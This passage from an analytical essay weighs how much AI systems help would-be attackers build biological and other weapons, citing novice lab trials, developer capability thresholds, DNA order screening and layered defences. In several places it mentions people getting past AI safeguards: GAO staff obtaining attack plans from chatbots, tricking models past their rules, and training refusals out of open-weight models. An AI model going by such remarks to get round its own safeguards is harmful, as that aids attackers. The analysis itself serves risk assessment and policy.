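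A similar figure for weapons would be harder to interpret, because students, novelists, journalists, worried parents and safety researchers all ask about plagues and nuclear bombs, and some people only want to see whether the chatbot will refuse. The GAO discussed its more than 300 requests with one company, which said that about a third had received harmless answers, another third refusals, and others a suggestion of something less harmful. So even people who were deliberately planning an attack left a largely innocuous record.

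The rarity of the motive makes the problem worse. The estimate of how many people would act on a wish for mass death ran from a few dozen to several thousand. If there are between 50 and 8,000, and a tenth of them use ChatGPT in a given week, as roughly a tenth of the world's population did in late 2025, OpenAI would have between 5 and 800 such users among 800 million. If it flagged one user in 10,000 as worrying, including all the dangerous ones, its list would have 80,000 names, and at most one in a hundred would belong to someone dangerous. At the low end of the estimate, the figure would be one in 16,000.

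No police force could look closely at all those people, and most of them would have done nothing wrong. Companies therefore need a threshold for telling the police, but a high one can miss someone who goes on to kill. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar because of concerns about violence. It did not inform the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. Eight months later Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The family of a badly wounded girl sued the company for failing to warn anyone.

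For every account like this one, there may be thousands of others that look just as alarming and belong to people who never hurt anyone, so the case for OpenAI calling the police may have been less clear at the time than it seems in hindsight. Still, a ban by itself only stops someone from using that account. They can open another, use a different company's model or do without AI.

Waiting for signs of an imminent attack is also a poor rule for the most destructive weapons. Somebody with a gun can go from planning to killing within a day, but making a biological weapon would take months, even with excellent help, and for nearly all of that time no attack would be imminent. The police would have the best chance of stopping the person near the beginning, when his questions would look most like a student's. A lower threshold for a few especially dangerous subjects would make sense, perhaps along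 with watching for users who keep coming back after refusals, since merely curious people usually lose interest.

### Whether the most dangerous people would ask

The premise that some of these people would ask an AI for help needs very little evidence, because only a few of them have to do so. Suppose that 50 people would act on a wish for mass death, which is the low figure, and that each has a one in ten chance of ever asking an AI system about it. The probability that none of them asks is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent. The true probability would be higher if they shared a reason to stay away, such as a fear of surveillance. But violent people have not stayed away from AI systems so far, and anyone afraid of surveillance can run an open-weight model on his own computer.

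It is much less certain how many people would ask seriously, persist after a refusal and have access to a model that could really help. Known cases are a biased guide because they include plotters whom police caught or who carried out their attacks, but leave out people who asked, got nowhere and gave up. They also leave out careful people who deleted their records or never used a company's service. These careful people are likely to be more competent than the plotters in the news, so known cases probably make AI-assisted plotters look clumsier than they are.

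Publicity may bias the record the other way. Reporters and prosecutors have a reason to mention a chatbot used in a bomb plot even if it contributed almost nothing, because chatbot use is still newsworthy and search engine use no longer is. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more plotters will too, so the number of plots that involve AI will rise even if AI causes none of them.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns CBRN weapons. Livelsberger, Bartkus, Gann, Banham and the Delhi bombers all turned to ordinary explosives, and none of them is reported to have asked an AI for a CBRN weapon. A sceptic would expect this, since violent people have nearly always preferred familiar weapons. But Tech Against Terrorism's list of thirty cases is too short to rule out rare exceptions. Even if all thirty involved ordinary weapons, CBRN weapons could still feature in up to about 10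 per cent of such plots, by the rule used earlier for quiet years.

Chat records could show whether people who build ordinary bombs prefer them or are settling for them. Earlier researchers could see only the weapon an attacker finally used. A chat record can also show what he asked about first, how the model answered, and whether he then turned to something easier. The information police have released about Livelsberger concerns explosives and ammunition, which suggests he had already chosen his weapon. If AI companies counted how many people who were later arrested had first asked about something far worse, they could answer this question about motive, which neither Carus's survey nor START's databases could settle.

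## How much AI helps an unskilled person

To test whether an AI system's answers bring someone closer to having a highly destructive weapon, researchers give some people an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how well they do at the same task. Chat records could show who asks about such weapons, but not whether the answers helped.

Researchers can express how much AI helps as a ratio or a difference. If 5 per cent of people succeed without AI and 10 per cent succeed with it, the ratio is 2 and the difference is five percentage points. The ratio is also 2 when a person's chance rises from one in a million to two in a million, so a ratio can sound impressive even when success remains very unlikely. Even so, by the earlier formula, doubling each person's chance roughly doubles the overall risk when that risk is small.

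### Exams, written plans and laboratory work

The cheapest test is to give the AI system an exam. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. When models still did worse than experts, companies could use such exams to help rule out danger. A high score is harder to interpret, because specialists write the questions in technical language that a novice would not know how to use.

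*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which novices did eight sets of biological tasks on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was about 17 per cent with AI and about 5 per cent without it, so the novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

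In other studies, people write a plan for an attack and experts score it. The review describes two from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild benefit from its model GPT-4, small enough to be due to chance. RAND found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. These results are too old to be much evidence about current models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, in which the AI company Reflection tested whether its model Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a model that was already available. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material uplift, but the sample was small and one participant's result was far from the rest, so the trial is weak evidence that the models don't differ. It also compared the models only with each other, so it doesn't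 show how much either adds to a search engine.

Even a plan that earns full marks may fail in practice, as the documents for the Soviet anthrax weapon did. Laboratory trials can show whether people can carry out the instructions. Researchers can't let novices practise on a dangerous virus, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. The trials leave out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as equipping a laboratory, keeping the project secret and delivering the weapon. Someone who failed the harmless tasks would be very unlikely to manage the real ones, but success at the harmless tasks is much weaker evidence that someone could carry out an attack.

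### The trial by Hong and colleagues

Such trials used to have ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest so far in the summer of 2025 and described it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most of the team worked for Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including YouTube, but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biological questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight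 weeks.

The five tasks together imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers kept the tasks separate so that participants could not combine them into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose what they needed from a list of supplies that included useless items. They could try as often as they liked.

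The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Hardly anyone had expected this result. The researchers had arranged for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to forecast it.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
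|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, this difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. But the researchers compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that one of them would look significant by chance. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the other group reached the step.

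The trial was well protected against bias. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and an independent statistician ran the random assignment. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, but none of the funders had authority over the design.

### What the trial could have missed

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

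With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference, more than three times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

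The researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86 per cent. This estimate is more informative than one based on nine successes alone, but the researchers chose the method after seeing the results and had to assume that the tasks were similar enough to combine.

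In the earlier example, eighty willing people each had a one in ten thousand chance of success per year, and the probability of at least one success in thirty years was about 21 per cent. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, that probability would rise to about 29 per cent. It would be 16 per cent at the low end of the Bayesian interval for the multiplier and 47 per cent at the high end. These figures wrongly treat a whole weapons project as one typical task.

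The same Bayesian model estimated a gain of only about 1.3 times over the whole sequence, although a gain of 1.4 times at each of three tasks might be expected to compound to nearly three times. One likely reason is that few people in either group could assemble the DNA, the one task at which the AI group did slightly worse. Small improvements at other tasks cannot add much if most people get stuck at the same one. Sandberg and Nelson allowed for this exception in their model of weak and strong attackers.

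### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The result seemed to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that practical skill is the main barrier. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show things that chatbots can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people using AI became somewhat less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

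A reanalysis of the trial suggests that the AI's own mistakes were also important. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose between several pieces of DNA, a step they could do entirely on a computer.

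The notebooks showed that many of the 56 people in the AI group who asked for the right pieces had asked for several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of them (41 per cent) finished the task. The original analysis had made poor lab technique look like the main problem because it compared those 12 with all 56 who had asked for the right pieces. If all 60 people who asked for materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12.

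That is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Two of the four people who wrote the analysis had advised on the original trial or commented on the paper, so it was not fully independent. But it gives a specific reason to expect newer models to help more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

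The trial also produced some evidence against the importance of practical skill. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Five internet users completed all three core tasks, which partly supports their warning. But the laboratory was already stocked, the tasks were simpler than real ones, and nobody had to hide what they were doing.

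### Anthropic's thresholds and tests

AI developers test their own models before release, and their findings are more worrying. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that, according to Anthropic's measurements, models from mid-2025 might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some areas. Hong and colleagues tested models from the same period, and their Bayesian interval for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling. Both findings could be right, because an average over laboratory tasks can hide a large benefit in planning or in one skill.

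Of Anthropic's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 matters most for an unskilled attacker. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

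In the *System Card* (2026) it published with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it finds this hard to establish with full confidence. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on a new biological weapon and materially improve their chances of success.

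The evidence came from several small exercises. On a virology exam with images, the model scored 0.56, compared with an average of 0.22 for experts. Seven chemists with the model did better than three who had only the internet. In another exercise, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack. They mostly reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic's strongest evidence of help with novel work came from a harmless problem, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them general microbiologists and three experts on plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using AI. Two of the general microbiologists' teams beat all three of the plant disease experts' teams. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of about 72 working days without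 AI.

We can learn little from these exercises about how much AI helps a novice, because all the chemists and at least one member of each biology team had doctorates. Anthropic notes that people got more from the model if they knew more science, and that the model stated invented figures as confidently as real ones. A trained chemist can recalculate such a figure, but a beginner may not notice the error. The judgement that the model could help someone with an ordinary science degree therefore rests largely on exam scores and expert opinion, without a direct test on such people.

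Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model, independent experts graded many of the plans, and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, scored tests of biological design. But Anthropic ran most of the tests, set the thresholds and made the final decision. It could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. A developer might understate a danger to sell its model, or overstate it to make the model look powerful. It would help with both problems if people with no stake in the result repeated the tests.

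In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5, treating it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' policies, an earlier version covered models that help moderately resourced teams with expert support. The current version requires the model to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that materially improves an expert team's chances might well have met the older description, so a rating below CB-2 doesn't mean that a model gives experts little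 help.

### When the AI does more than advise

In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI could help novices only if they asked useful questions, recognised good answers and followed them by hand. An AI agent can do some of this itself, checking its results and trying again without the user needing to understand what went wrong.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three kinds of task that combine biology with programming. All the agents did better than the median human expert on each. One task was to write instructions for a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid. In three experiments, a real robot following instructions from an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly. With the robot, the agent needed no manual skill to do a kind of work that most of the novices had failed at, although the two tasks were not the same.

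If AI agents can carry out the steps that stop most people, studies of AI advice could badly understate how much agents would help. Suppose a novice must complete six steps, with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of the first five and a 1 per cent chance at the sixth. The overall chance is about 0.08 per cent. Advice that made success at each of the first five steps 1.4 times as likely would raise it to about 0.4 per cent. An agent that helped only with the sixth step, raising the chance there to 50 per cent, would raise the overall chance to almost 4 per cent.

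Agents still have weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether they could use records from real research projects to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and often showed that they had the necessary knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. A novice, unlike an expert, probably could not supply that hint.

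Impressive results from automated laboratories also depend on people. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory ran them. The project made a protein for 40 per cent less than the previous best cost. But people chose the problem and set the limits, and the largest improvement came when they gave the model new tools and better ingredients at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. The laboratory belonged to a biotechnology company, and an attacker would have to buy similar equipment or persuade an owner to run the work.

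Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one, or done unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism. This is reassuring for now, but it does not show how much an agent could help a person who asked.

### Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks

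AI would probably do very little to help an unskilled person build a nuclear bomb, since neither advice nor an AI agent would supply the fissile material. A radiological device also depends on getting radioactive material.

Cyberattacks are almost the opposite case, because an AI agent can do much of the work itself on a computer. They are also easier to study, since people can attack practice systems without endangering anyone. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools. Such a trial can resemble a real attack much more closely than a laboratory exercise with harmless materials can. A large uplift in hacking would not imply a similar one in biology, where someone still has to keep organisms alive.

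### The trial that would settle the matter

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026, although the *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions that Reflection has begun work on some. A convincing trial would randomly assign novices to three groups. One would have only the internet, another current chatbots without safeguards, and the third agents that could plan the work and operate equipment. Each group would attempt the same continuous project with a harmless organism, starting with an empty bench and a budget, and would have many months to finish it.

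It would also need many more people. If 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded again, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 1,300 in each to detect a 1.4-fold increase. The groups could be smaller if extra time let more people finish.

Hong and colleagues' trial cost 1.9 million dollars, which a senior author, writing for METR, compares with the cost of developing a leading biology exam. He thinks finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, since this one took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so he proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker exams can be trusted.

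Ethical concerns also limit such trials. A continuous project would be more realistic than five separate tasks, but it would teach hundreds of people how the steps fit together. Publishing a large effect could show attackers which AI system to use. The participants would also be paid volunteers, whose motivation differs from that of people who have been angry for years and would keep working after the trial ended.

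Even clear evidence that AI helps novices would not imply a proportional increase in the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people to only double if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and some outbreaks caused by people would be accidents that involved no novice.

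## Whether safeguards and defences can stop enough attempts

Someone who gets useful help from an AI system still has to obtain materials, make a weapon and release it, and others can interfere at each step. An AI company can refuse the request or call the police, and a supplier can turn down the order. If the weapon is contagious, doctors and health officials can limit its spread. None of these measures stops everyone, so their combined effect depends largely on how many attempts each one stops and whether the same people get past all of them.

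### Stopping the request

The first obstacle is the model's own training. Amodei writes that the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models, a document describing how they should behave, consists mostly of general principles but contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to produce CBRN weapons. He accepts that people can trick any model into breaking its rules. In mid-2025 Anthropic therefore added a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons even when someone has tricked the model into producing it. Amodei says the classifiers have generally held up well even against sophisticated attacks, though this is the company's assessment of its own product.

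GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concludes that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, partly because they cannot easily distinguish a harmless request from a malicious one. Attackers keep finding new methods, so safeguards need constant and expensive upkeep. Developers also have stronger incentives to improve performance than security. A few months later, GAO staff got usable attack plans from four leading chatbots.

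Safeguards also cost money. On some of Anthropic's models, the classifiers account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company can save money by dropping its classifiers while the public bears the extra risk. No company can solve this alone, so he wants legislation. He would start with rules requiring companies to disclose what they do, but thinks the time for specific requirements on biological weapons may be near.

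A filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also sometimes block a vaccine researcher or a student. Companies can reduce this problem by checking who people are and giving verified scientists wider access. Such checks should work best against an anonymous person with no scientific background, who is also the person Amodei thinks AI would help most. They would do little against a trusted insider. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attacker would have passed almost any identity check.

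Reporting a user to the police can end the whole project, while a refusal ends only one conversation. Bostrom points out that the threat of punishment is not enough to deter the apocalyptic residual, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker afterwards. Reckless people such as Richard Handl are easier to deter, but an early arrest works whether or not the person fears prison.

### Screening orders for DNA

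An attacker who gets past an AI company's safeguards still needs materials. A biological weapon requires an organism, and one possible source is made-to-order DNA, which commercial suppliers sell to laboratories for ordinary research. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains that a supplier screens an order by comparing it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order.

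American suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 drew attention to the danger, and private developers wrote the first screening software a few years later. The government's first guidance, in 2010, was only advice. Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system". Careful suppliers pay for screening and sometimes refuse orders, which less careful competitors may then accept.

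In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, researchers tested this system by ordering genetic sequences from the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled the suspicious order. Defenders of the industry can reply that the suppliers sent only pieces of DNA, which take considerable skill to turn into a virus. The customers were also real researchers, so a check on them might have found nothing alarming, and no federal law required the suppliers to refuse.

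These are good reasons not to conclude that 36 companies would have armed a terrorist. They are less convincing as a defence of the screening, because a malicious insider would also look like a genuine researcher, and the difficulty of the later steps is a separate protection that AI might weaken. The test is better evidence of how suppliers behaved without binding rules than of how they will behave in future.

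The United States has since adopted stricter rules for some buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the existing framework within 90 days. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, about 15 months after that deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life science research may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen all but the shortest sequences, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set the standards and test whether suppliers meet them.

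The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. They must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

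The policy's main weakness is that it binds only people who take federal money, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Privately funded laboratories and companies are also exempt. This gap is large even among professionals, since *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everybody, but nothing compels them to. A later administration could also rewrite the policy.

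Congress could close the gap. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules on gene synthesis screening. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the Washington think tank AEI, says the rules would cover every supplier selling to American customers and would include audits and tests that try to defeat the screening. The House has its own bill. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, though NTI reports that major American suppliers support legislation for the whole market.

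Most suppliers are outside any such system. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own policies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

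The biosecurity group Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure applies only to the suppliers that screen, a supplier picked at random would stop a dangerous order about 72 per cent of the time. That would be far better than two out of 38. But an attacker needs only one supplier, and if refusals had no consequences, someone who tried four at random would have about a 73 per cent chance of finding one that filled the order. If every refusal led to a police visit, the first order would probably end the attempt. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as refusing them.

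Gammack warns that screening orders against known threats becomes less reliable as AI helps people design sequences unlike anything in nature. Screening also does not stop someone who takes an organism from a laboratory that already has it. Other controls on biological materials are patchy. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says that American border officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and that the authorities have discovered unlicensed laboratories only by accident.

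### Limiting the harm after a release

If an attacker releases a contagious disease, the remaining defences can only reduce the damage. Amodei lists early detection, cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment, rapid vaccine development and treatments. He supports work on all of them but thinks people should not expect too much from them, because a disease spreads by itself while the response requires organising huge numbers of people.

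He is pessimistic because infections multiply quickly. If each infected person infects two others and each round takes five days, a month's delay allows six more rounds, and the number of new cases grows 64-fold. Vaccines usually take much longer than a month. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation.

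Partial measures give some reason for hope because their effects multiply. Suppose each patient would infect two people on average without any measures, and better masks, cleaner air and early isolation of patients each prevent a quarter of the infections that would otherwise occur. With one measure, the average falls to 1.5 and the outbreak still grows. With two, it falls to about 1.1. With all three, it falls to about 0.84 and the outbreak shrinks. Masks and clean air can also work against an airborne disease nobody has seen before, whereas a specific vaccine can't be developed until someone has identified the cause.

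### How the layers combine

Safety engineers sometimes compare a series of defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but something gets through only where the holes line up.

Suppose that safeguards on AI models, controls on materials and police work each stop 90 per cent of the attempts that reach them. If the three layers are independent, so that getting past one makes a person no more likely to get past the next, each attempt has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, chance of succeeding. The probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

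Improving any one layer from 90 to 99 per cent would reduce the probability to about 10 per cent, and so would adding a fourth layer that stops 90 per cent of attempts. The result is the same whichever layer improves, so it makes sense to start with the one that is cheapest to improve.

An "attempt" here means one that would have succeeded if nobody had interfered. Most real attempts would fail anyway because the work is hard. If only one in 100 would succeed without interference, 1,000 real attempts would give about a 1 per cent chance of a success with safeguards in place. The practical obstacles that sceptics emphasise therefore make the safeguards far more effective, and AI that removed those obstacles would leave the safeguards with many more viable attempts to stop.

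It is optimistic to assume that the layers fail independently, because some people are better than others at getting past all of them. A trained scientist with a respectable employer could pass an AI company's identity check, satisfy a supplier and give the police no reason to investigate. Suppose that one attacker in ten is like this and has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each layer, while each of the others has a chance of about 5.6 per cent. Each layer, tested separately on a random mix of attackers, would still stop 90 per cent of them. But about one in 79 would get past all three, compared with one in 1,000 if the layers were independent, and nearly all of those who succeeded would be from the capable tenth.

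| Defences | Share that gets through | At least one success in 80 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 63% |
| Three layers that tend to fail together | 1 in 79 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Two independent layers, with no safeguards on the model | 1 in 100 | 55% | over 99.9% |

Eighty attempts against layers of defence that tend to fail together are about as dangerous as 1,000 attempts against layers that fail independently. Testing each defence separately would not reveal this, so officials would need exercises in which the same team tries to get through the whole series. They could also choose defences that rely on different kinds of evidence. A supplier that checks only the customer's employer repeats the AI company's check, but one that also examines the DNA being ordered may catch a person whose credentials are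 perfect.

### Models that anyone can run

The table's last row shows what happens if the first layer is missing, as it largely is for someone using an open-weight model. No company sees his questions, so none can filter the answers, close his account or report him. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, but people with modest skills can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall copies already on other people's computers.

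This matters only if open-weight models are good enough to help. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trail the best closed models by about four months. That figure describes general ability, and an open-weight model could be further behind in biology, especially if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. But if the gap in biology was the same, then before the end of 2025 open-weight models had caught up with the closed models for which Anthropic introduced its classifiers that spring and summer. Restrictions on closed models would then provide only temporary protection.

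People who want to restrict open-weight models argue that publication is irreversible, so developers should test for dangerous abilities first and withhold any model that has them. Only a few organisations can afford to train models near the frontier, which makes this rule easier to enforce than one covering every user. Opponents answer that these organisations are in several countries, and one that refuses to cooperate can undo the others' restraint. Published models also let outside researchers study AI safety, and they keep a few companies from controlling a powerful technology.

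Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that governments can keep dangerous abilities from spreading for long. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so controls would have to cover ever more people and become increasingly intrusive. She calls the time between an ability first appearing in a leading model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", and argues that society should use it to strengthen its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience for similar reasons.

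Four months is a short buffer, however. The new American screening policy will take full effect 29 months after the president asked for it, and even then it will cover only part of the market. If a dangerous ability had appeared in a closed model on the day of that order, and in an open-weight model four months later, attackers could have used it freely for about two years before the defence was ready. Toner's approach can work only if governments begin building defences well before a model has the dangerous ability.

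Restricting publication can also give people time to build defences, so the two approaches conflict less than the dispute suggests. In the same example, a rule that delayed the open-weight model until a year after the closed one would have cut the unprotected period from 25 months to 17. Such a delay helps very little unless someone uses it to get a particular defence working. A sensible rule would restrict only models that fail tests for biological weapons, where the danger is greatest.

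### Attack and defence in biology and computing

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to cause a harm with those needed to prevent or contain it. Amodei worries more about biology than computing because he thinks this balance is less favourable to defenders in biology, and because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. He holds this view even though AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale and AI-assisted biological attacks have not.

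Computers are easier to protect than people, largely because software fixes are easier to distribute. Once a company has fixed a fault in its software, it can send the fix to a billion computers at almost no extra cost. Giving eight billion people protection that costs ten dollars each would take 80 billion dollars, plus staff to deliver it and the consent of everyone who receives it. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair faults in their own software before an attacker finds them. Biologists can use AI to look for weaknesses in the human body, but they cannot rewrite the body to remove them.

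In computing, the balance between attack and defence still depends on people doing the work of fixing faults. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff may leave a known fault uncorrected for years, which would give a faster attacker the advantage. Amodei claims only that defence has some hope of keeping pace if people invest in it. Defenders in biology have an advantage of their own, because making a biological weapon takes long physical work that somebody might notice, whereas an attack on a computer can take minutes and need no materials. Cyberattacks are therefore likely to be far more common, though the worst biological attack would do much more harm.

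This difference affects what to do about open-weight models. A published model that is good at finding software faults helps attackers and defenders at the same time, and defenders can use what they learn immediately. A model that is good at biology may also speed up vaccine research, but a vaccine takes months to reach people. Four months might be enough time to fix the most important software, but it is far too little to protect a population against a new disease.

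Bostrom's principle of differential technological development recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or at least soon afterwards. He mentions disease monitoring and better air filters as work worth speeding up. The principle can help even if every possible technology will eventually exist, because their order of arrival still matters. But Bostrom does not think it would solve the problem by itself, since in some fields destruction may always be easier than defence.

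### Bostrom's remedies and their price

All these measures would fail in Bostrom's imaginary world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, because controls on materials would be useless and nobody would need an AI system's help. Bostrom therefore asks what could protect civilisation against unforeseen dangers in general.

He rejects stopping technological progress altogether as unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. He also argues that reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving that number would lower the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent.

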